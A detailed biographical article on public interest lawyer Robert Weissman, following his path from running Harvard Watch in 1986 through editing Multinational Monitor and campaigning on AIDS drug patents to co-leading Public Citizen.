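# Robert Weissman's career, from Multinational Monitor to co-president of Public Citizen

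## Harvard, law school and the start of his work for Ralph Nader

Robert Weissman is an American public interest lawyer, working for causes rather than paying clients. He has led Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation in Washington, D.C., since September 2009. He led it alone until July 2024 and is now co-president with Lisa Gilbert. Before leading Public Citizen, he edited *Multinational Monitor*, a magazine about multinational corporations, for twenty years, and for most of that time he also directed a campaign group, Essential Action. Public Citizen has also worked on artificial intelligence since 2023.

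Weissman has spent his whole career in organisations that trace back to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. He started in 1986, as a Harvard undergraduate, with a one-person project to investigate the university.

### Nader's organisations

Nader graduated from Harvard Law School in 1958 and became known as a campaigner for safer cars. He began using students as investigators early on. In the summer of 1968 he sent seven law students into the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive advertising and business fraud, according to The Pop History Dig's *Nader's Raiders*. They interviewed its staff, searched congressional and public records, and gathered the material for a report. A year later he had a hundred students at work in Washington. In a speech at Harvard that autumn, he urged student activists to expose the costs that companies did not count, such as pollution and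 unsafe products, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Nader Discusses Role of Students* (1969).

Nader went on to found several permanent organisations. He founded Public Citizen in 1971 and was its first president; Joan Claybrook later ran it for 27 years. He also founded the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which does research and advocacy, and Essential Information, the parent body of both *Multinational Monitor* and Essential Action. According to Public Citizen's announcement of Weissman's appointment, *Robert Weissman, Longtime Corporate Accountability Expert and Activist* (2009), the magazine reported injustices and Essential Action aimed to get them put right. People moved easily among these groups. For example, Robert Fellmeth, one of the seven students of 1968, chaired the Public Citizen Foundation when it picked Weissman in 2009.

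The groups all worked on corporate accountability, using exposure, law, regulation and public pressure to make companies answer for harm they cause. Nader's case for it began with the legal nature of the company. He told a Harvard audience in 1995 that a corporation is an "artificial entity" with immunities and advantages that no ordinary person has, and that it uses them to influence politics. The Harvard Crimson's *Nader Attacks Corporatism* (1995), which credited him with at least eight major federal consumer protection laws, also reported his doubts about exposure as a remedy. He thought laws requiring politicians to disclose their donors had failed because money still got around them, and he wanted public funding of elections instead.

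### Harvard Watch

Nader announced Harvard Watch on 28 October 1986. Weissman, who was studying social studies and had served as a delegate on the Undergraduate Council, the student government, took the year off to run it. The Center for Study of Responsive Law, which had recently published a book on Harvard Law School and had also issued reports on other Harvard graduate schools, funded the project. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Nader Project Begins To Monitor Harvard*, Nader would tell Weissman what to research, and Weissman was the only person at Harvard involved.

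Nader, a critic of big business, explained why he had targeted a university by saying that "universities are too valuable to become adjuncts to the Fortune 500". Harvard's governing body, the President and Fellows of Harvard College, is usually known as the Harvard Corporation. It has held the main legal responsibility for the institution since a charter of 1650, according to its *Report to the University Community* (2010). Its seven members in 1986 were the president, the treasurer and five Fellows. They chose their own successors, met about every two weeks, and decided questions ranging from investment policy to honorary degrees.

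Weissman named four subjects for investigation: the university's governing structure, a proposed student-faculty commission on discipline, Harvard's contracts with companies, and the business ties of individual professors. Nader spoke most about the business ties. He wanted professors' outside work, their "moonlighting", on the public record. He argued that government, industry and the universities were society's three independent sources of information, and that this independence would be lost if industry and the universities joined forces. He accepted that universities needed private money for research but objected to donors attaching conditions. Weissman complained that the faculty controlled the disciplinary system, with students only advising, and that the system discouraged protest by treating political offences differently from others.

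His main argument was that the Corporation was "seven white men who meet in secret", published no notes, owned all of Harvard's property and made the final decisions without consulting anyone affected. He repeated a joke by the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had called the Corporation "our politburo" while introducing the Philippine president, Corazon Aquino, a few weeks earlier, and said it was "a very accurate assessment".

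Weissman objected that the board was both secretive and unelected. Publishing its minutes could end the secrecy, but the board would still be unelected. He believed students, faculty and workers all had a right to help set policy. He did not expect the Corporation to disband within a year, but said that was the direction to move in. To show that other arrangements worked, he was researching universities in the United States and abroad where students had a part in decisions.

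Weissman listed his methods as reports, published articles, community meetings and an "activist role" in making the university more democratic. "By myself I can exert at best only minimal pressure," he told the Crimson, so he aimed to draw in other students. Nader added that administrators normally defeat student campaigns by waiting for the students to graduate, and that Harvard Watch would outlast them.

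*Students Pressure for Corporation Response* (Moses, 1986) reported that 19 student and alumni organisations and more than 500 undergraduates had already asked the Corporation to open one of its November meetings. Divestment campaigners, who wanted Harvard to sell its investments in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa, had sent the first letter. Andrew Heiskell, a Corporation member and former chairman of Time Inc., replied that a board which met everyone who asked "would no longer function".

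Harvard's president, Derek Bok, had a different reason for refusing. He had written to the Undergraduate Council that the Faculty, not the Corporation, settled most matters of direct concern to undergraduates. The editors of the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, replied in *Closed Doors* with a poll of 500 students. The two issues that concerned those students most were divestment and professors' tenure, and the Corporation had the final decision on both.

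### The critics

Harvard officials responded to Harvard Watch within days. The university's general counsel, Daniel Steiner, doubted the value of the work because the people doing it "seem to have their minds made up", according to Baker's *Nader Plan To Monitor Harvard Criticized*. Steiner also said that people at Harvard discussed its governance almost daily and that a great deal of published information explained how it worked. Henry Rosovsky, a professor who sat on the Corporation, said the project reminded him of Accuracy in Academia, a conservative organisation that monitored professors it suspected of liberal bias.

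Nader replied that everyone brings principles to a study, but that he could promise accurate facts. He asked the critics to wait and see how much debate the project prompted.

Steiner had a point about open minds, since Weissman belonged to the Southern Africa Solidarity Committee, one of the groups pressing Harvard to divest, and had endorsed the comparison with a politburo before Harvard Watch had published anything. These commitments are a reason to check Weissman's findings, but Steiner did not contest the most important one, that the Corporation kept its proceedings private. The published information was also less complete than Steiner implied, because university rules closed internal records for 50 years unless the administration gave special permission.

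Rosovsky's comparison was weaker. Accuracy in Academia was interested in what professors taught, while Harvard Watch meant to look at who ran the university and who paid its researchers. The Harvard Crimson's editorial *Target Harvard* drew this distinction, welcomed Nader and noted that Bok himself had often publicly worried about outside sponsorship of research. Because Harvard Watch had a staff of one undergraduate, the student editors did not expect the Corporation to topple soon.

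Rosovsky returned to the subject twenty years later in *Governing Harvard* (2006), a conversation published by Harvard Magazine. He likened the Corporation to the executive committee of an ordinary board. D. Ronald Daniel, another former member, added that it made few decisions as a group and that the president drove the discussion. If they were right, Weissman had overstated the board's part in running Harvard. His charge of secrecy still holds, since a small group advising the president in private is no easier for outsiders to follow. Harry Lewis, a former dean of Harvard College, made much the same complaint two decades after Weissman in HuffPost's *Harvard's Secret Seven*, writing that the board still did not announce its meetings or report its decisions.

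### The petition and the report

In March 1987, Harvard Watch and the Committee on University Practices, a new student group with 20 members, started a petition. Yoo reported in *Nader Group Starts Drive For Petition* that it demanded that the administration open its internal documents and publish the Corporation's agenda and minutes. It also called for Bok to deliver an annual paper on the state of the students and then face them in an open forum. "We want to see the University match its ideals," Weissman said.

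Nader came to Harvard on 25 March to support the drive and spoke to a nearly full hall. He proposed a "meet your rulers" day with the Corporation and a student voice in choosing honorary degree recipients, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Nader Calls for Student Activism*. He scolded his audience for being "overrated and underactive".

The group's main publication was an 87-page report on Harvard's governance, released in December 1987. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Report Raps University Governance* (1987), it recommended that the Corporation publish edited minutes and reserve at least one seat for a woman and one for a member of a minority. It also recommended that students help select honorary degree recipients and sit on academic committees of the Board of Overseers, Harvard's other governing board, and it again proposed the annual paper on the state of the students. These requests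 were modest compared with abolishing the Corporation, which the project's head had talked of doing.

Bok had rejected the central proposal, to publish the Corporation's minutes, before the report came out. He said this would burden the administration and be of little use to undergraduates, because so little of what the Corporation discussed concerned them.

The newspaper's account included no recommendations on professors' outside work or company contracts, although these topics made up half of the original plan. Meanwhile, Harvard's commercial ties grew. In September 1988 the university said it was raising $30 million from outside investors to start companies based on medical research. Eight years earlier, controversy had led it to drop a plan to invest in a professor's genetic engineering work. The Los Angeles Times' *Harvard Has Controversial Scheme to Fund Research* reported that academics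 saw a potential conflict between knowledge and profit. Harvard's vice president, John Shattuck, said there could be no conflict because Harvard would not choose the investments.

### What changed at Harvard

The Corporation never held the open meeting that students had requested in 1986, but it began meeting small groups of them privately, first in the spring of 1987 and then every year. *Open and Shut Case*, an editorial in The Harvard Crimson, credited the 1988 invitation to a petition drive that divestment activists had led the year before. That drive was separate from Harvard Watch's petition for minutes, though Weissman's two causes drew on many of the same people.

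Weissman, by then back on the Undergraduate Council, was one of six delegates it named for the session with the Corporation on 14 March 1988. The council had also wanted to bring Noah Berger, a leader of the open-meeting drive, but the Corporation would admit only council members. Palmore, in *Council Selects Delegates For Corporation Meeting*, reported a vote of 38 to 15 for the slate, on which Weissman was the only delegate from outside the council's executive board. In *A Council Cave In*, The Harvard Crimson's editors called him "as capable as anyone" of making the case for an open meeting, but they thought the council should have stayed away rather than accept the Corporation's terms.

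By April 1989 the Corporation had also appointed its first woman, the Washington lawyer Judith Richards Hope, and had agreed that students from outside the council could attend that year's meeting and that students would set the agenda. Hecht described both changes in *Student Government Questions* without crediting Harvard Watch for either. The appointment matches one of the 1987 recommendations, but pressure over the all-male board went back at least to the student protests of 1969, so it would be a stretch to credit Weissman with it. The Corporation stayed at seven members until December 2010, when it voted to expand to 13 after its own review, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard University governance to change* (2010).

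A later coalition of students and alumni also called itself HarvardWatch and described itself as independent and unaffiliated. In January 2002 it published *Trading Truth*, on the university's links with the collapsed energy company Enron. *Trading Truth* took up the neglected half of the 1986 agenda and argued that Enron's money had shaped Harvard research in favour of energy deregulation. The group admitted that it had no evidence of wrongdoing, according to the press report *Harvard Could Face Inquiry Into Enron Links*. Nader endorsed the group's call for disclosure.

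### Law school and the first posts

Weissman graduated summa cum laude from Harvard College in 1989 with a B.A. in social studies. He earned his J.D. magna cum laude from Harvard Law School in 1995 and is a member of the bar in Ohio, where he grew up.

Weissman became editor of *Multinational Monitor* in 1989, the year he left college, and finished law school in 1995. An American law degree normally takes three years of full-time study, so for part of that time he was presumably editing a Washington magazine while enrolled in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Public Citizen gives both sets of dates but does not explain whether he worked remotely, took leave or shared the job. The magazine kept publishing while he studied, and lists ten issues each for 1993 and 1994.

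He took over Essential Action in the year he qualified, and in 1996 he became an attorney at the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which had funded Harvard Watch a decade earlier. He kept all three posts until he moved to Public Citizen. The table's dates from 1989 to 2009 come from Public Citizen's *Robert Weissman*, a biography on file with the House of Representatives.

| Years | Post | Organisation |
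|---|---|---|
| 1986–1987 | Head and only member | Harvard Watch |
| 1989–2009 | Editor | *Multinational Monitor* |
| 1995–2009 | Director | Essential Action |
| 1996–2009 | Public interest attorney | Center for Study of Responsive Law |
| September 2009–July 2024 | President | Public Citizen |
| Since July 2024 | Co-president, with Lisa Gilbert | Public Citizen |

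## The magazine Multinational Monitor and the campaign group Essential Action

Ralph Nader founded *Multinational Monitor* in 1980, and it published its last issue in May/June 2009, a few months before Weissman moved to Public Citizen. It came out monthly and later every two months, and it carried no advertising. According to Public Citizen, it focused on labour, the environment, indigenous rights, public health and consumer protection.

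A description quoted in SourceWatch's *Essential Action* calls the magazine's sister group the "international corporate accountability campaigning arm" of Essential Information. Weissman often did both the reporting and the campaigning. Public Citizen calls him Essential Action's director, but *The 10 worst corporations of 2008* (Weissman, 2008) lists him as co-director, and he had also been listed that way in 1999.

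### Articles, lists and a book

Multinational Monitor's *Taming the Drug Lords* (1999) gives an idea of the magazine. Weissman wrote the issue's lead article, on AIDS drugs. Amy Allina and Cindy Pearson examined tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug that can cause blood clots and endometrial cancer, and Lisa Hayes looked into why drug companies were giving money to patients' groups. The issue also had an interview with Sidney Wolfe, director of Public Citizen's Health Research Group.

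A regular feature, the Lawrence Summers Memorial Award, mocked companies that went to great lengths to justify unethical conduct. It took its name from a 1991 World Bank memo in which an aide to Summers, the bank's chief economist, proposed moving toxic waste to poor countries. Summers later said the memo was satire.

Every year the magazine also named the ten worst corporations. The list began a year before Weissman became editor, since Multinational Monitor's *Corporate bullies* (1998) was the eleventh. Its introduction warned that big business was "eating out the democratic foundation of the United States". In a news report that Global Policy Forum reposted, Weissman said the 2000 list showed "the consequences of corporate power run amok".

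Weissman's regular co-author was Russell Mokhiber, the editor of *Corporate Crime Reporter*, a legal weekly in Washington. They wrote a weekly online column, "Focus on the Corporation", according to the Southwest Research and Information Center's review of their 1999 book, *Corporate Predators*. The book has about sixty pieces of roughly three pages each. In one, they reported that a researcher writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had attacked attempts to link breast cancer to environmental oestrogens without disclosing that a chemical industry association paid for a fifth of his work. They also described earlier conflicts of interest at the journal.

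In his Texas Observer review, *Ink, Inc*, Andrew Wheat thought this was the book's strength, because daily newspapers reported such incidents one at a time and missed the pattern. Wheat, who disclosed that he had once worked at *Multinational Monitor*, still complained that the book did not explain how corporations had acquired so much power or how to bring them under democratic control. The Nation's *The Company Picnic* called the book a useful survey that "just touches the edges" of a very broad field.

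Weissman was much more specific about remedies when he wrote about medicines.

### Patents and the price of AIDS drugs

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to make and sell an invention for a fixed period, in exchange for publishing how it works. A drug company with a patent has no direct competitor and can largely set its own price. Because most medicines cost little to make, the patent accounts for much of what buyers pay.

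Countries long disagreed about whether to patent medicines. In *A Long, Strange TRIPS*, a law journal article published the year after he left law school, Weissman (1996) noted that Switzerland had granted drug patents only since 1978 and Italy since 1979. Argentina and Brazil had granted no drug patents until shortly before he wrote. India patented only the process for making a drug, so a rival could sell the same drug if it found another way to make it.

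TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, ended most of this variety. From 1995 it required members to grant 20-year patents on both products and processes, although developing countries had five to ten years to comply. Weissman argued in 1996 that the agreement was less strict than it looked and left room for compulsory licences.

With a compulsory licence, a government lets someone other than the patent holder make a patented product, usually for a royalty. In Weissman's example, South Africa would license a Bristol-Myers Squibb AIDS drug to a local manufacturer, which would sell it under a generic name and pay the American company on each sale. With parallel importing, South Africa would buy the company's own drug in France, if the price was lower there, and resell it at home without the company's permission.

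*Aids Drugs for Africa*, Weissman's lead article of September 1999, reported that combinations of HIV drugs cost about $12,000 a year in many African countries and that compulsory licensing could cut the price of medicines by 75 per cent or more. He gave no source for the 75 per cent figure, but his 1996 article had some evidence on it. Generic drugs in the United States could fall to about 17 per cent of the brand's original price once enough competitors entered the market. The effect was smaller in Canada, which used compulsory licences and where licensed drugs cost about half the American price in 1983.

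In an April 1999 column, Mokhiber and Weissman cited Thailand, where the price of treatment with fluconazole, a drug for a brain infection common in AIDS patients, fell from $14 to $2 a day when Pfizer's exclusive rights ended and two Thai companies began making it. This happened without a compulsory licence, but a licence would create the same competition. The 75 per cent estimate was therefore reasonable where several manufacturers were ready to compete. A cut of that size would still have left the drug combination costing $3,000 a year, and they admitted that even "reasonably" priced drugs would remain out of reach for many infected Africans.

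### The dispute over South Africa's Medicines Act

In 1997 South Africa, where by Weissman's figures 22 per cent of adults had HIV, passed a Medicines Act that authorised both parallel importing and compulsory licensing. The government at first meant to use only parallel importing. That July the health minister, Nkosazana Zuma, told American drug companies that South Africa should not have to pay more for drugs than Australia.

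In early 1998, 41 drug companies and their industry association sued the South African government. *Driving a decade of change*, a history of the campaign for access to medicines, reports that the plaintiffs argued the act breached the constitution and TRIPS.

The US government sided with the companies. The Office of the US Trade Representative publishes an annual "watch list" of countries whose intellectual property rules it objects to, as a warning that sanctions may follow. The threat was credible because the United States had put 100 per cent tariffs on $39 million of Brazilian goods in 1988 after a complaint from the drug industry. The United States put South Africa on the list in May 1998, and a month later announced that it would suspend tariff preferences for some South African goods. It listed the country again in April 1999, and also complained that South Africa was leading calls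 in the World Health Organization for weaker patent protection of drugs.

Weissman took his most damaging evidence from the State Department, which reported in February 1999 that US agencies had waged an "assiduous, concerted campaign" against the act. Congress had withheld aid to South Africa until it received this report, so the department had a reason to make the campaign sound vigorous. But the watch listings and the tariff decision show that the United States did put pressure on South Africa.

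Vice President Al Gore was involved because he and Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's deputy president, co-chaired a commission on relations between the two countries. *A Conflict of Health and Profit* (Gellman, 2000), a Washington Post investigation that drew on official accounts of their meetings, found Gore's record more mixed than Weissman had described. In August 1998 Gore offered to accept parallel imports if Washington could approve each purchase, and Mbeki's government eventually refused. In February 1999 Gore warned Mbeki that the dispute could overshadow relations between their countries. A month later, Gore's office helped block a proposal to move South Africa to the "priority" list, one step closer to sanctions.

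Opposition in the United States had been weak until then. In July 1997 Nader wrote to Gore with James Love, who ran another group Nader had started, the Consumer Project on Technology. They got no answer. In March 1999 Love's group, Médecins Sans Frontières and Health Action International held a conference on compulsory licensing in Geneva, with more than 120 delegates from 30 countries, according to MSF Access Campaign's *AIDS and essential medicines and compulsory licensing*. Lois Boland of the US Patent and Trademark Office presented a statement there conceding that TRIPS set only minimum standards. It added that in talks with individual countries "we may, and often do, ask for commitments that go beyond" them.

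In April about 700 people demonstrated in Washington, and police arrested 16 of them outside the headquarters of the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA. The Philadelphia and New York chapters of ACT UP, a direct-action AIDS group, organised the protest with other members of the new Health GAP Coalition. On 16 June activists interrupted Gore's announcement in Tennessee that he was running for president, and they followed him to New Hampshire and elsewhere, chanting "Gore's greed kills". Reporters who had ignored the patent dispute began to cover it.

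The US Trade Representative, Charlene Barshefsky, approved a settlement within days, and the two governments announced it on 17 September 1999. South Africa reaffirmed that it would respect its international patent obligations, and the United States dropped its objections to the act. Weissman called the settlement a "total U.S. capitulation" because South Africa had only repeated what it had already promised.

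He credited the protesters with the victory, but Gellman later reported that Gore's staff had begun negotiating with the South African embassy by late May, and that the proposed settlement reached Barshefsky's office on 14 June, two days before the first disruption. Gore's national security adviser, Leon Fuerth, insisted that the demonstrations had not brought about the deal. However, the proposal went unsigned while opponents lobbied against it, and Barshefsky signed it on the day of a New Hampshire protest. She said that it was largely ACT UP and other AIDS activists who had "galvanized our attention". The protests probably secured and hastened a settlement that officials had already drafted.

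### The drug industry's arguments

PhRMA and its allies argued that compulsory licensing and parallel importing infringed companies' property rights. Weissman replied that patents had always had limits, which companies knew when they applied for them. The United States itself issued compulsory licences for products ranging from pesticides to computer chips, and under the trade rules the patent holder received a royalty. Boland's statement made it hard to present American demands as mere enforcement of TRIPS. It did not settle whether the South African act fully complied with the agreement, and the court never ruled because the companies withdrew their lawsuit in 2001.

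The industry's second argument was that high prices paid for research. Tom Bombelles of PhRMA warned that companies would "choose not to develop medicines which will not be patent-protected". Weissman (1999), in *AIDS and Developing Countries*, a policy brief, gave several answers:

- The US government had paid to develop the two leading candidates for licensing, AZT and ddI, at its National Institutes of Health.
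- Companies routinely exaggerated what a new drug cost them.
- Lower prices would increase sales, so that royalties might make up for some or all of the lost income.
- Africa accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the companies' international sales.

For AIDS drugs, the strongest of these points is Africa's tiny share of sales, because companies could recover their research costs in rich countries. The point does not apply to tropical diseases, which have no rich market and which Bombelles's warning would also cover. Weissman had conceded in 1996 that there was "at least a grain of truth" in the claim that patents encourage research into local problems. He proposed then to pay for such research publicly, through a share of royalties or a tax on drug sales, an idea he developed from Love's suggestions.

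PhRMA also argued that complex drug regimens would fail without clinics and supervision, and that patients who missed doses would develop resistant strains of HIV. Its medical officer, John Siegfried, quoted an AIDS researcher who called this a "recipe for disaster" when he spoke to a House subcommittee in July 1999. Peter Lurie, a doctor at Public Citizen, answered that the remedy was to help patients keep to their treatment, as health workers had done with tuberculosis in poor countries. He added that high prices made resistance worse because poor patients took partial courses to save money.

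According to Nader's *Gore: Do the Right Thing*, Lurie also argued that resistant strains could not make things worse for people who would die without treatment anyway. That is true of those patients, but they could pass a resistant strain to someone the drugs would otherwise have helped. Lurie's first answer is better because he acknowledged the danger and proposed a way to reduce it.

Mark Grayson, a PhRMA spokesman, told the San Francisco Chronicle (1999) that many imported medicines came from places like India and that half the time they had no active ingredients. This is an objection to fake medicines, whereas in Weissman's example of parallel importing, the buyer gets the original manufacturer's product.

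### Who made the drugs available

When Public Citizen appointed Weissman in 2009, it wrote that he had "helped make HIV drugs available to the developing world", and its biography of him still uses those words. He did take part in the campaign. In 1996, before South Africa passed its act, he made the legal case for compulsory licences, and in 1999 he explained the issue in articles for activists and policymakers. During the protests, the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Gore and AIDS Drugs*, a notice offering experts to journalists, listed Weissman of Essential Action alongside Lurie and a member of ACT UP Philadelphia.

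Weissman was therefore reporting on a campaign in which his own organisation took part. *Multinational Monitor* disclosed this at the end of his September 1999 article, in a note saying that Essential Action had "worked to change U.S. policy". The article attributed the campaign's arguments to "South Africa's defenders", a group that included Weissman. He gave the credit to AIDS activists and Love's group, though, and did not use the article to promote himself.

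Zeller (1999), in *A Gadfly for the New Millennium*, also gave Love a central part, reporting that the protesters relied on his research, although an administration official called his assertions "considerable exaggerations of the truth". Love was among the activists who met officials at the White House on 22 June, along with Paul Davis and Asia Russell of ACT UP Philadelphia. Health GAP's *Our Story* says that Alan Berkman, a New York doctor, founded the coalition in early 1999, and claims that its protests forced the change of policy. Gellman's investigation, Zeller's profile and Health GAP's history do not mention Weissman or Essential Action.

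The American reversal did not get drugs to patients. In May 2000 President Clinton extended the new policy to the rest of sub-Saharan Africa, but not to Thailand, Brazil, Argentina or India, where Weissman had also wanted the pressure to end. South Africa still had no generic AIDS drugs that month. In December, *A Turning Point That Left Millions Behind* (Gellman, 2000) reported that the discounts drug companies had offered were benefiting few people.

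In 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, about 97 per cent below the $12,000 that Weissman had reported. According to Salon's *The AIDS-drug warrior*, the offer resulted from Love's negotiations with Cipla's head, Yusuf Hamied. Governments then began issuing compulsory licences to buy generic versions. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* gives the example of Brazil, which issued its first in 2007 for the HIV drug efavirenz and saves about $30 million a year.

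The activists had a law to defend because South Africa's government had passed it and refused to repeal it under pressure. The government then made little use of its victory. According to Salon, it said in 1998 that it would not issue compulsory licences and in March 2001 that it would not use parallel imports either. Mbeki, by then president, publicly questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. *Turning dread into capital*, a study of South Africa's AIDS diplomacy, puts the preventable deaths from 2000 to 2005 at more than 330,000, after his government refused to provide HIV drugs to millions of people.

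Public Citizen's wording is fair if "helped" means that Weissman was one of many people who worked to remove a legal and political obstacle. The headline of its 2009 announcement, which credited him with helping to lower the cost of the drugs, is harder to support, since the best evidence suggests that Love and Cipla brought prices down.

### The protests of April 2000

Weissman had already connected AIDS with the policies of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which attach conditions to their loans to governments. His 1999 policy brief objected that their programmes made poor patients pay towards their treatment, and that debt payments took money from public health. On 16 April 2000, protesters tried to stop delegates from reaching the IMF's spring meeting in Washington. Food First's *A-16 Mobilization for Global Justice* (2000), an account by one of the participating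 groups, reported 25,000 protesters and more than 1,300 arrests, and gave the slogan as "Break the Bank, Defund the Fund, Dump the Debt!"

Weissman (2000) wrote in *Puppets, Protesters and Police* that the two institutions both held their meetings despite the blockade and that things would "never be the same" for them.

Public Citizen later called Weissman a leader in organising the protests. Nichols (2000), in *The Beat*, named five groups that took the lead in coordinating more than 400 organisations, but Essential Action was not among them. Green Left's *Protests begin to clarify anti-globalisation debates* listed it among the organisations that supplied leading strategists. Weissman's group evidently helped plan the protests, while others did most of the coordinating.

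## Leading Public Citizen since 2009

Joan Claybrook announced in December 2008 that she would step down as president of Public Citizen, which she had led since 1982. In *Veteran Consumer Advocate Announces Departure from Premier Public Interest Organization*, Claybrook (2008) credited the organisation with helping to make airbags standard in American cars and to defeat, by one vote, a 1995 bill that would have weakened regulators' power to set health and safety standards. Public Citizen's budget had grown many times over during her presidency. She stayed on the board and helped look for a successor.

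The board chose Weissman, who was 43, and announced the appointment on 8 September 2009. Fellmeth, the Foundation's chairman, praised his "brilliant mind and fierce independence" and said Weissman could master patent law and economic theory and then put them to political use, citing the AIDS drug campaign as an example.

Weissman told Public Citizen that his top priorities were climate change, health care, financial regulation and campaign finance reform. He called climate change "the defining issue of the next 50 years". On health care, he wanted a single-payer system, in which one public insurer covers everybody, and he complained that President Obama and the leaders of Congress had refused to consider it. He also promised to invest more in organising people online and in person.

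Weissman said he was proud to follow both Nader and Claybrook. According to InfluenceWatch's *Public Citizen*, a profile from a conservative research group, the organization had distanced itself from Nader in 2001, after his Green Party candidacy drew blame for Al Gore's defeat in the 2000 presidential election.

### Structure and money

Public Citizen consists of two legally separate non-profits. Public Citizen, Inc., founded in 1971, can lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction. The Public Citizen Foundation, set up in 1982, pays for research, public education and lawsuits. Donors can deduct gifts to it, and in return the law limits how much it can lobby.

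The Foundation took in $26.7 million in the year to September 2025, up from $19.9 million the year before, according to Public Citizen Foundation's *Financial Statements*. Contributions doubled to $15.2 million. The Foundation spent $17.8 million and ended the year with net assets of $40.7 million. Public Citizen, Inc. is smaller, with revenue of $8.4 million in its 2024 filing, according to Impala's *Public Citizen Inc*, a summary of its tax return. In 2011 its revenue was $3.8 million. The two organisations together claimed 500,000 members and supporters when Weissman arrived.

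The table shows the Foundation's spending on the main divisions in the year ending September 2025. It excludes publications and general public education, which cost another $4.8 million, and all spending by Public Citizen, Inc.

| Division | Subjects | Foundation spending |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Program | Climate change, fossil fuels, nuclear power, renewable energy | $4.1 million |
| Litigation Group | Lawsuits, many of them against federal agencies | $2.3 million |
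| Health Research Group | Safety of food, drugs and medical devices; access to care | $1.2 million |
| Texas office | State energy, transport, ethics and campaign finance | $1.1 million |
| Access to Medicines | Drug prices and patents | $0.8 million |
| Congress Watch | Money in politics, consumer protection, financial regulation | $0.3 million |
| Global Trade Watch | Trade agreements | $0.2 million |

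Energy and climate work, Weissman's first priority in 2009, now receives more money than any other division. Earmarked donations covered about 70 per cent of its cost, so its size depends on donors' preferences as well as his. Congress Watch received $2.4 million from the Foundation a year earlier, so a single year's figures don't reliably show how much a division matters.

Public Citizen still refuses government and corporate grants, according to its newsletter, Public Citizen News (2026). Most of its money comes from individuals and foundations, as its *Annual Report* page explains. InfluenceWatch lists George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York among the funders.

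### The campaign to overturn Citizens United

In January 2010, four months after Weissman started, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that corporations could spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they acted independently of candidates. The Court based its ruling on the Constitution, so Congress could not reverse it with an ordinary law. The same day, Public Citizen began a campaign for a constitutional amendment. Weissman set up a project called Democracy Is For People to run it.

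The campaign asked town councils and state legislatures to endorse an amendment, then used their support to lobby Congress. Weissman and Gilbert recalled in Public Citizen News (2024) that even close allies had at first called the idea unrealistic. By 2024, they wrote, more than 800 cities and towns and 22 states had endorsed an amendment, every Democratic presidential candidate since 2016 had supported one, and a majority of the Senate had voted for it.

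An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by 38 states. A simple majority in the Senate falls well short of that, and a state's endorsement of the idea does not count as ratification. The support the two leaders listed also came largely from Democrats, who could not reach two-thirds without Republican votes.

Meanwhile, corporate election spending kept growing. The same issue of the newsletter reported research by Public Citizen's Rick Claypool, who found that cryptocurrency companies had put more than $119 million into the 2024 elections, nearly half of the $248 million corporations had contributed so far that year.

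Weissman and Gilbert admitted that they had "a ways to go" but argued that the campaign had "normalized the idea of constitutional amendments". They were trying to win support for another, the "No Kings" amendment, to overturn the Supreme Court's July 2024 ruling that presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. They expected this to be easier because they thought many Republicans would come to think the ruling gave presidents too much power.

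### BP and the ban on federal contracts

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. More than 200 million gallons of oil flowed into the sea. On 14 May Public Citizen called on drivers to boycott BP, and more than 5,000 people had already signed its pledge.

Phil Flynn, an energy analyst, thought boycotting BP was a mistake. He told Blake (2010), in the ABC News report *Boycotting BP*, that petrol stations brought in so little of BP's revenue that even a massive boycott would barely affect the company and would hurt "the wrong people". USA Today also opposed the boycott. In Public Citizen's *Our answer to USA Today*, Weissman did not dispute the economics but replied that a boycott would send BP a message that its safety and environmental record was unforgivable.

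Public Citizen's next demand threatened much more of BP's income. On 7 June the group asked the Defense Department to end six contracts with BP, worth $2.1 billion, and to suspend and eventually debar the company. Suspension bars a company from new federal contracts while the government looks into its conduct, and debarment bars it for a fixed period. Tyson Slocum, who runs the group's energy programme, wrote that BP's guilty pleas and its settlements over price-gouging made it an unreliable contractor.

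The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended BP from new federal contracts on 28 November 2012, two weeks after the company agreed to plead guilty to crimes connected with the spill. BP kept its existing contracts. Slocum (2012) welcomed the decision in *EPA Should Be Applauded for Blocking BP From New Federal Contracts*. Six days after the suspension, Public Citizen wrote to the EPA asking it to exclude BP for at least the five years of its criminal probation. It cited BP's conduct before the explosion, its earlier offences and its obstruction of Congress. BP had told Congress that it believed 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking, when its internal estimates were far higher. Weissman argued that BP had promised to improve before and should now have to prove it "over a period of years".

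BP sued the EPA in August 2013, and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, supported it in court. In its brief, which it summarises in *BP Exploration & Production Inc., et al. v. Gina McCarthy*, the Chamber objected that the EPA had disqualified BP's headquarters because of a violation at one facility, and had suspended affiliates around the world only because BP owned them. The Chamber argued that this "punishes entities that share no blame" and would make government contracting less predictable for everyone.

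Public Citizen filed a brief supporting the EPA, replying that the laws and regulations clearly allowed a suspension this broad, according to Public Citizen's *BP v. EPA*. Courts had convicted three BP subsidiaries of environmental crimes over an oil spill in Alaska, a refinery explosion in Texas that killed 15 workers, and Deepwater Horizon. The EPA therefore had good reason to look beyond one facility and suspend the parent company. The Chamber's objection is stronger for affiliates that had no part in these events. The court never decided the question, because BP dropped its lawsuit when it settled with the EPA in March 2014.

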